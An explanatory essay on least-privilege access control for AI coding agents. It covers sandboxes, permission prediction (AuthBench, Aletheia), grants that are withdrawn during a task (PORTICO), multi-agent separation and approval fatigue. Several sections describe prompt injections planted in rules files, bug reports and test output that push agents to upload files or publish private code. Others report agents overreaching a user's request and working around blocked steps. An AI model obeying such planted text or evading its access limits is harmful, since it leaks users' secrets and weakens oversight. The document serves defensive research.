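Even a tool that runs entirely on the user's machine is only a retrieval filter. It limits what the agent reads through that tool, but it doesn't stop the agent from opening the omitted files with another command. An access boundary, such as a sandbox, blocks a file whichever command the agent tries.

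SWE-Pruner filters output only when the agent chooses to attach a question. The instructions warn the agent that filtered code may lack details and suggest rereading the surrounding lines without the filter. They also advise it to read whole files instead of searching first, since the filter will shorten them. The published settings filter only text of at least 500 characters, so the shop's three-line .env file would reach the model in full.

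Relevance filters are also the wrong way to hide secrets from an agent. If the agent asks why the tests can't connect to the database, the line with the database password is probably the most relevant one in the project, so a good filter would keep it.

Ignore lists can have the same limits. Cursor's text index covers the files that Git tracks, and the editor applies .cursorignore only when the agent asks for results. It does not apply the list to terminal commands. In *Delete index button disappeared*, a user had listed some large SQL files in .cursorignore to save tokens. This is sensible because an occasional read through the terminal costs little money. If the files held customer records, one such read would send them to the provider.

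Deny rules can reduce clutter or protect secrets. Anthropic suggests them for generated files and third-party code, and notes that a developer who works on the generated files can override the project's exclusions in local settings. This flexibility is helpful for reducing clutter, but a team protecting secrets would need a rule that individual developers can't override.

To keep withheld text from the model's provider, a team has to select the text on hardware it controls and block the agent's other routes to the original. A local text search or SWE-Pruner can select the text. A sandbox that excludes the protected files can block the other routes, as long as any search tool running outside the sandbox excludes them too. If the agent needs a few lines from a protected file, a separate local program could read the file and return only those lines, as the build broker did for Roy's compiler.

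Such a program couldn't let the agent fall back on the unfiltered file, so any line the program wrongly removed would stay hidden. Wang and colleagues' agents had that fallback, so their resolve rates don't show how well an agent would work without it.

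## Working out the needed permissions before the task: AuthBench and Aletheia

Limiting an agent's access requires a list, made before the work starts, of the files and commands the task will need. If the list is too short, the agent can't finish the task. If it is too long, the agent can read things it doesn't need, such as passwords or customer records. The list could come from a person, from a model that predicts what the task will need, or from running the task repeatedly with different permissions removed.

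### Limits that people set

People tend to grant much more access than a job uses. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) cite an analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build or test a project), 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed. They also describe a programmer who connects a coding assistant to GitHub with a common type of access token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the programmer can open. Summarising one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but the next task might be fixing a failing build, which requires write access.

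Making the choice simpler doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision.

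This group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved every action individually (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked. The tasks were everyday ones such as email and shopping. A programmer who writes a deny rule for `.env` faces an easier decision than someone setting one rule for all private information.

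Rules written by specialists can also allow harmful actions and block harmless ones. Joos and Pradel describe a hand-written set of rules that let a malicious tool delete a system file but blocked seven harmless calls, including edits to source files.

### AuthBench: asking a model for the list

A model could write the list instead, since it can inspect the project and knows how programmers usually work. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic terminal tasks. The model receives the instruction and the terminal environment, and before any work starts, it must write a policy listing which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and programs check whether the task succeeds and whether an attack succeeds.

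Frontier models often wrote policies that left out permissions the work required but granted unused or sensitive ones. Suppose the shop's agent has to fix `refunds.py` and run its tests. A model might let it edit that file, run the test program and read the whole data folder, which exposes customers' records in a copy of the database. If the policy omits access to a settings file and a temporary folder that the test program needs, the tests won't run and the agent can't finish.

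Making the model generally stricter or more generous wouldn't fix such a policy. A stricter model might remove the data folder but would be no more likely to add the settings file, while a more generous one might add the file but leave the folder in. One missing permission can also stop a chain of commands, so a policy that is 90% complete may be no more useful than one that is half complete.

More reasoning made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. Models that granted too much access still exposed sensitive files, and models that granted too little still wrote policies under which the task failed. Asking the same model several times and taking the most common answer would therefore probably repeat its usual mistake.

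Yan and colleagues attribute the errors to asking for two things at once, because a single answer has to find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one. Their remedy separates these jobs:

1. The model simulates the task from start to finish and lists every permission it might need.
2. It then checks each entry for a reason in the task and for sensitivity, and removes those it can't justify.

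For the refund repair, simulating the test run should reveal the settings file and the temporary folder. The second step should remove the data folder, because the repair doesn't use it. This method raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and made attacks less successful for every model tested. But a simulation can include only steps the model foresees. In the login repair, for example, the model discovered `tokens.ts` only after opening `auth.ts`.

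### Predicting permissions from the request

A separate program can also predict permissions from the wording of the request, before the agent has read anything. Text planted in the repository then can't influence the prediction, although a malicious request still could. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tried this on 600 office requests for an invented company. Each request had a label listing which of 15 permissions it required, such as reading a database or sending external email. These are the results on the 100 requests kept for testing:

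| Classifier | Requests given an unneeded permission | Requests denied a needed one |
|---|---|---|
| Simple word-frequency model | 33% | 43% |
| RoBERTa-large, a small model trained on 500 requests | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, shown six examples | 42% | 11% |

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system should deny a needed permission in fewer than 10% of requests and have a precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either language model met both conditions. Raising the confidence required for each permission reduced unnecessary access but blocked more legitimate work.

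Even so, predicting permissions removed much more access than job roles did. Limiting each department to its own permissions removed 27.9% of risk-weighted access, and adding the small trained model raised this to 84.4%. The 84.4% includes needed permissions that the system removed by mistake. The permissions for code repairs would probably be harder to predict, because a bug report may describe only a symptom, whereas an office request often names the system it concerns.

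### Aletheia: removing one permission at a time

A team can remove a permission and see whether the agent still succeeds, instead of predicting which permissions the task needs. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for the permissions requested in rules files, where attackers are known to plant instructions.

In their example, a developer asks an agent to rename the function `calculateTotal` to `calculate_total` without changing its behaviour. The rules file tells the agent to upload `artifact.tar` to another machine first, using the copying program `scp`. A language model translates that instruction into three permissions. Aletheia then runs the task four times, each time from a fresh copy of the project:

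| Run | Permission removed | Can the agent upload the file as instructed? | Can it rename the function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Read `artifact.tar` | No | Yes |
| 3 | Run `scp` | No | Yes |
| 4 | Connect to the other machine | No | Yes |

In every run, the agent sees the same rules file, including the instruction to upload the file. In the last three runs, the sandbox blocks the upload, but the agent can continue the renaming. The same tests then check the function. These tests must come from outside the rules file, or an attacker could define the upload as part of the task.

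Let *C* be the sandbox with every requested permission and *C*<sub>−*p*</sub> the sandbox without permission *p*. *A*(*C*) is the set of operations that *C* allows. Aletheia calls *p* unnecessary for the task if all of these hold:

- the tests pass after the run in *C*
- the tests pass after the run in *C*<sub>−*p*</sub>
- *A*(*C*<sub>−*p*</sub>) ⊊ *A*(*C*), which means that the second sandbox allows strictly less

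The last condition deals with overlapping permissions. If the rules file also requested access to the whole project folder, the agent could still read `artifact.tar` after losing the specific permission for it. A successful run would then not show whether the agent needed the file.

Aletheia needs *n* + 1 runs to check a rules file with *n* permissions, and it flags the file if at least one permission proves unnecessary. It flagged all 314 malicious rules files in the experiment and three of the 85 harmless ones, or 3.5%. With so few harmless files, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 10%. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

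The experiment was easy in some respects. It used the same renaming task for every file, with GPT-5.5 as the agent, and renaming a function requires so little access that almost any hidden request exceeds it. An attack would be harder to detect if it abused access the task needed, such as a connection to a package server during a software update.

The low rate of false alarms also depends on the permissions that every run had from the start, which covered ordinary work such as editing the source files and using the development tools. A rules file that asks for permissions already on that list can't raise an alarm, because removing its request changes nothing. Aletheia checks what a rules file adds to the list, so someone still had to decide in advance what ordinary work requires.

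### What a passing test shows

A passing test shows that the agent could do this task, as these tests define it, without the access that Aletheia removed. Other tasks may need that access: an agent can rename a function without connecting to a package server, but may need the connection to add a library. Shi and colleagues therefore treat an unnecessary permission as a reason for suspicion, not proof of an attack, and suggest testing each rules file on the kinds of work it was written for. The tests may also miss a requirement. If they check only the function's output, an agent that couldn't read the project's style guide could pass with code that the team would reject.

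A failing test doesn't prove that the permission was necessary either, because the agent may have chosen a poor plan or run out of turns. Identical runs can also end differently, as Sam-Bodden found. Aletheia therefore draws no conclusion from a failure.

Testing permissions separately also can't show whether several can be removed together. Suppose a rules file requests two editing programs, either of which can rename the function. The agent still succeeds if only one is removed, so Aletheia correctly reports that each is unnecessary on its own, but an agent that lost both might be unable to make the edit.

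### When there is more than one minimum

The two editing programs show that a task can have more than one smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often this happens in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. Xu counts one set of permissions as smaller than another only if the larger set allows everything the smaller one does and more. A set that is sufficient for a task is minimal if no smaller set is sufficient. Two minimal sets are rivals when each allows something the other doesn't.

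On Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had more than one minimal set of permissions, depending on the type of account access. The highest figure comes from only 24 tasks. On Google's services, the share was 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, so these figures describe the permission systems, not how often agents encounter the problem in practice.

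Minimal permissions for the same task can differ greatly in what they expose. One Microsoft task, listing and creating records of which apps have access, has two minimal permissions, one reaching 355 operations and the other 11. Microsoft's four-level privilege scale puts both at the top level. Neither is smaller in Xu's sense, because the 11 include at least one operation that the 355 don't. For reading project details in Google's BigQuery database service, one minimal permission covers 286 operations, of which 144 can change something, while the other covers 565, of which 61 can. The better choice depends on whether the team is more worried about what the agent can reach or what it can change.

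The same thing can happen in a codebase. Suppose the shop's refunds are sometimes a penny off because `refunds.py` rounds half-pennies differently from the invoices. The agent is allowed to edit `refunds.py` but has to find out how the invoices round them. The function in `invoice.py` contains the rule, alongside confidential discount formulas. `past_invoices.csv` shows amounts before and after rounding, alongside 300 customers' names.

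| Other files the agent may read | How it can find the rounding rule |
|---|---|
| Both | Read it in the code or work it out from the amounts |
| `invoice.py` only | Read it in the code |
| `past_invoices.csv` only | Work it out from the amounts |
| Neither | Guess |

The agent can repair the bug with either `invoice.py` or `past_invoices.csv`, so a test that removed one file at a time would mark both as unnecessary. With neither file, the agent might still guess correctly and pass. The two minimal sets contain the same number of files, but a team concerned about personal data would let the agent read the code, and a team like Roy's might let it read the invoices. Moving the rounding function into its own file would give the agent a third way to repair the bug without exposing the formulas or the customers.

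AuthBench allows for some of this. The AuthBench paper acknowledges, in a passage Xu quotes, that the instruction alone doesn't determine the boundary, because agents may solve the same task in different ways. Its programs also check whether the task succeeds, so a policy can prove workable even if it differs from the reviewed answer.

Models are good at picking out a minimal set of permissions but less good at choosing between alternative sets. When Xu gave six frontier models a mix of minimal and larger sets, all sufficient for the task, they chose a minimal one 99.0% of the time. But in 22.1% of decisions, they chose a set that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's risk measures: operations allowed, operations that change something, services reached and administrative powers. In a separate test where every option was minimal, the models chose the narrowest 54.6% of the time,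 which rose to 79.9% when they were told how many operations each option allowed. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

### Training a model to use less

Training can also teach a model to leave unneeded permissions unused, so that a generous list does less harm. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, did this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with downloadable weights, on 1,500 synthetic tasks. They scored each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting many things at once and leaving lasting changes. Each task came with a limit for each kind, and only use above the limit counted against the model:

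excess = max(authority used − authority the task allows, 0)

For example, if the task is to read a bug report and suggest a patch, reading the report is within the limit and editing the code is excess. These limits avoid part of the problem of rival minima because they restrict the kind of access and don't name particular files. Completing a task added 0.60 to the model's reward, while excess authority and blocked actions reduced it. A model that refused to act would avoid those penalties but lose most of the reward.

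Tu and Tu then ran the model 2,896 times on 500 tasks it hadn't trained on. The published counts imply the first figure for the untrained model:

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 68.9% | 99.3% |
| Completed it without excess authority | 64.4% | 98.5% |
| Completed it with excess authority | 4.6% | 0.8% |

The share of runs completed without excess authority rose by 34 points, but about 30 of those points came from the model completing more tasks. Restraint also clearly improved, with the share of completed runs that had excess authority falling from 6.6% to 0.8%. These results are from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that training run reached 97.6%, while the other two reached about 86%.

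The restraint carried over poorly to unfamiliar tasks. On ToolPrivBench, an outside benchmark where a less powerful tool is always enough, the trained model chose an unnecessarily powerful one in 45.0% of cases, compared with 45.2% before training. After 400 more training tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, the rate fell to 38.1%. Adding an instruction to prefer less privilege lowered it further to 26.7%, with almost no change in task success.

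Training therefore doesn't remove the need to work out permissions in advance. Tu and Tu had to set the limits for every training task themselves. They recommend keeping permission checks and sandboxes around the trained model, because training can reduce unnecessary requests but can't block those the model still makes.

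## Granting file access during the task and withdrawing it: PORTICO

A list of permissions made before the task starts can't include files that the agent finds it needs only once it is reading the code. PORTICO, which Igor Santos-Grueiro presents in *Lingering Authority*, starts by giving the agent access to a short list of files. It grants access to others when the agent reaches the part of the task that needs them, and withdraws that access when that part is over.

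"Lingering authority" is Santos-Grueiro's term for access that an agent keeps after the reason for it has ended. An agent that needed a file in the morning can usually still open it in the afternoon, when a planted instruction might lead the agent to use the file for another purpose.

### A timeout setting that crosses two files

In the paper's main example, an agent has to carry an optional timeout (a limit on how long a program waits) from `src/api.py` into `src/serialization.py`:

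| Step | What the agent does | How PORTICO responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts the task | Offers `src/api.py`, its test file and the command that runs those tests |
| 2 | Tries to read `notes/packaging.md` | Refuses, because the task gives no reason to read it |
| 3 | Asks for access to `src/serialization.py` | Grants it from the next step |
| 4 | Reads and edits that file | Allows both |
| 5 | Runs the tests, which pass | Withdraws the access |
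| 6 | Tries to open `src/serialization.py` again | Refuses |

An ordinary permission rule for the project folder would have allowed both the notes and the second source file for the whole session. PORTICO distinguishes them by means of a task contract, which someone writes before the agent starts. The contract for this task lists:

- the files the agent may use from the beginning
- the files it may request, and the stages of work in which it may request them
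- the events that end such a grant
- what stays off limits, here the packaging notes, changes to the list of required packages, and all network access

The agent can request any file, but a request succeeds only if it matches an entry in the contract. The agent can't add an entry by justifying its request, so an agent following a planted instruction can't gain access to a file by arguing for it.

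When a request succeeds, PORTICO creates a handle, a code that stands for a particular file and a particular use of it. The agent's file tools accept handles instead of paths. An agent that remembers the name `src/serialization.py` therefore can't open the file without a live handle. In simplified form, PORTICO allows an operation only if

no ban covers it **and** the current stage permits it **and** (it was on the starting list **or** a live handle covers it)

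Closing a grant cancels its handle. PORTICO removes the handle from the model's options at the next step and rejects it if the model sends it anyway. A grant closes after an event that the model can't fake, such as a test run that PORTICO launched or a decision by an authenticated person. If the model only writes that it has finished the subtask, PORTICO logs the sentence and leaves the grant open. The agent needs another event that it can't fake to regain access to the file.

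PORTICO checks the agent's tool calls but not which files a permitted program opens while running, so a case like Roy's compiler would still need a separate control.

### Tests of late access

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it:

| Test | PORTICO | Without withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
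| Let the agent reread a file after the grant ended | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Let a script write to a file with an old handle | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Let a model use an old handle to change files, alter Git data or reach the network | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The split is perfect because the two systems differ only in whether old handles still work. The tests show that withdrawal works as Santos-Grueiro designed it to and didn't disrupt the work that came before. They don't show how often an agent would return to an old file unprompted, because in the last two tests a script or a planted instruction told it to. The samples are also small, and the ten runs include repeats of the same tasks. The main model was Qwen3-Coder 30B, a mid-sized open model. Three newer models were each tested on three tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed all three under PORTICO and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed one, as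 they did without withdrawal.

The ability to add files during the task made a larger difference to everyday results. Santos-Grueiro ran 37 small coding tasks five times each:

| Access | Tasks completed | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list only | 21% | 100% |
| PORTICO, with grants and withdrawal | 87% | 100% |
| One fixed list of allowed tools for every task | 97% | 92% |

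Many of these tasks were designed to require a file outside the starting list, so the 21% can't be used to predict how a narrow list would do in ordinary work. It does show how badly a narrow list can fail when the agent can't extend it. Grants recovered most of the loss. The perfect scores for staying within the contract are less impressive than they look, because PORTICO enforced the same contract that was used to count violations.

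Withdrawing access can cause an agent to fail a task it would otherwise complete. In extra runs on real Python projects such as Flask and Requests, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while a version that kept access for the whole task succeeded in all 42. Some contracts closed access too early or gave the agent no way to reopen it, and some models didn't request it again. In the main run, every system completed all 14 tasks from these projects, so the effect of withdrawal depends heavily on the contract and the model.

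Somebody has to write that contract, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long this takes or whether two people would write the same one. Eight templates did cover the structure of all 70 tasks in the collection. PORTICO doesn't catch mistakes in the contract. When Santos-Grueiro wrongly listed the packaging notes as a file the agent could request, PORTICO let the agent read them. A model could draft the contract, but the models in AuthBench tended to omit permissions the work needed and include sensitive ones.

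Whoever wrote the timeout contract also knew that the change would involve `src/serialization.py`. Nobody knew in advance which files the login repair would involve, so a contract for it would have had to let the agent request a wider group, such as the whole login folder. The agent could then have requested files that it turned out not to need.

### Text that stays after access ends

Withdrawing write access stops an agent from changing a file again, but withdrawing read access doesn't remove the text the agent has already read from its context. The harness sends that text to the provider again with every later request. Santos-Grueiro warns against treating withdrawal as a way to erase what the model has read.

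In the ten refused rereads, for example, the agent had already opened the file, so the refusal kept no information from the model unless the file had changed or had dropped out of the context.

Withdrawing access protects text that the agent hasn't read yet. Suppose the shop's agent gets access to a server log to trace a failed refund. It reads the 40 lines around the error, which include six customers' names, and loses access after the tests pass. It can no longer read the rest of the log or anything the server writes there later. But the six names are still in the context, the transcript and the provider's copy, and the harness keeps sending them.

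To stop sending the names, the harness would have to cut those lines from the conversation or start a new session, and neither would delete what the provider already has. For confidential text, the decision to allow the first read therefore matters far more than the decision to end the grant. The size of the grant matters too. An agent can read the whole log in a minute, so access to all of it for that long exposes more than access to 40 lines for an hour.

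### A session that remembers what it has read

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent begins with little access and can borrow more within limits set by its owner. Borrowed access expires, in their example after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The access an agent holds also draws on a budget that refills over time. The model can see how much of the budget each kind of access uses, so it can choose a route that uses less or return access early.

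The program that issues the loans also labels the session according to which of three things it has had access to: untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way of sending data out or changing things. No session may have all three, a combination close to Willison's lethal trifecta. The labels remain after a loan expires because whatever the agent read is still in its context.

Prices rise as a session approaches the forbidden combination. If it has *k* of the three properties, the normal price is multiplied by

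1 ÷ (1 − *k*/3)

This gives a multiplier of 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. The base price is 1 unit a minute for reading and 3 for writing. An agent that has seen public bug reports, which count as untrusted text, pays 1.5 units a minute to read a public project's code. Borrowing write access as well gives the session a second property, so the price of both becomes (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. This gives the agent an incentive to find the bug before asking for write access.

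Parkinson and colleagues simulated an attack in which a bug report contains instructions for the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gets temporary read access to eight private repositories before the budget runs short. When it tries to publish through a pull request, the issuer denies permission because publishing would complete the forbidden combination. The issuer denies permission again after all eight grants have ended, because the session still carries the label for sensitive data. A system that checked only current access would have allowed the second attempt.

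In this simulation, the private code stays off the public site, but a real agent could have read all eight repositories, and a hosted model's provider would have received the text. Reading has the lowest basic price in the scheme because these prices reflect what an operation can change, not how confidential a file is. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure takes only seconds. They recommend either banning access whose misuse can't be undone or requiring approval for each use.

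The labels also block legitimate work. An agent that has read private code and a public bug report can't write to a public project unless someone approves an exception, even if the owner wants to release the private code. Parkinson and colleagues chose the simulation's numbers to illustrate the idea and haven't tested whether models respond to the prices.

### Separate permissions for each agent

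A harness can also divide a job among several agents with different access. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes one called CapScope. Before any agent opens a file, a model uses the user's request and the names of the project's files to predict what access the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and sets it as a fixed upper limit, so text planted in a file can't raise it. A coordinating agent then gives each subagent part of that access. One subagent can edit the source code, and another can run the tests but not edit the code.

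The experiment used one model, five small Python repairs and an instruction planted in one of five places, such as the README or the test output. Each arrangement had 75 runs:

| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| The same banned actions for every task | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| A list made for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
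| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

With a shared list, the agent that reads the poisoned test output also has the write access the repair needs. CapScope gives that access to a different agent. On average, CapScope took more than twice as long as running without limits, and agents often repeated a refused action instead of moving on. Two of its seven failed repairs happened because the predictions left out a necessary write permission.

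Bouras and colleagues don't present CapScope as a way to keep files confidential. Every agent may read the whole repository by default, and a command such as `grep` can look outside the folders assigned to an agent. But the same division could limit reading. A team could let only one subagent open the server log and have it return the cause of the error without the customers' names. The harness could then discard that subagent's context to stop the log lines from being sent repeatedly, which withdrawing access alone can't do. The provider of a hosted model would still receive the log lines once.

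### Asking a person each time

Instead of using a contract, a harness could ask the user whenever the agent requests something new. Claude Code has long worked this way for commands and edits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and describes "approval fatigue", where people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

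Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's controlled study of dangerous commands provides better evidence. Developers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check in auto mode didn't get worse as sessions grew longer.

These numbers concern commands and edits. Claude Code allows ordinary file reads and searches without a prompt, and in auto mode they also skip the classifier, because Anthropic sorts tools by whether they can change anything. That is a reasonable way to prevent damage, but it doesn't protect confidentiality, because reading a file discloses its text to the provider.

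Asking about every read would add many more prompts. In the *ContextBench* runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about 14 retrieval steps per issue, so a programmer who had to approve each step would see more than 50 prompts over four issues. The programmer would also have to judge whether the agent needed a file before anyone had looked inside it.

People seem to think harder about larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but a single request to read the login folder for the duration of one repair might still get more thought than 14 requests for separate files. Parkinson and colleagues also combine requests. In their simulated attack, an agent whose job is to summarise public bug reports requests access to 22 private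 repositories at once, and the owner can notice the mismatch much more easily than in 22 separate prompts.

### What enforcement costs in Boundary-Bench

PORTICO and CapScope ran mostly on small, purpose-built tasks. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested security restrictions on a wider range of work with a tool called Boundary-Bench. They ran 12 coding agents, each a pairing of a model and a harness, on 89 terminal tasks. Under the strictest policy, the agents had no administrator rights, could reach only approved internet addresses, and couldn't change files outside a small workspace. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they saw only ordinary error messages.

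Every agent did worse with the restrictions than without them. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the mean cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost rose the least, though its success rate fell by 18.0 points.

Seven tasks became impossible. Six required the agent to write to a protected folder, and the seventh needed a file from a blocked site. On the other 82 tasks, the success rate fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points.

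Most of the additional failures were on tasks where the policy blocked the usual method. Before running any agents, Davidovich and colleagues checked whether each task's published solution still worked under the strictest policy:

| Tasks | Success without restrictions | Success under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Published solution still worked (50) | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| Only a new solution worked (32) | 70.3% | 54.5% |

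Agents seldom gave up early. More often they ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer. A close look at 200 restricted runs of two tasks found that almost all the extra work went into getting around the blocked step, for example by compiling a program they couldn't install normally.

This bears only indirectly on how much an agent should read. The policy limited writing, network access and privileges but let the agent read anywhere, so Boundary-Bench didn't measure how much hiding files would hurt the agent's work. Hiding files could do more harm than the limits it tested, because an agent that can't install a program in a system folder can often put it in the workspace, whereas nothing can replace a file that holds the only record of a rule. It could also do almost no harm if the work never needs the hidden files, as on the 50 tasks where the published solution still worked. A team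 could find out by having its agent redo some past repairs with the proposed limits in place.

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents look elsewhere for information they have been refused. Completed repairs therefore wouldn't show that the limits had kept the text private, and the team would also have to check the transcripts for the text it meant to withhold.
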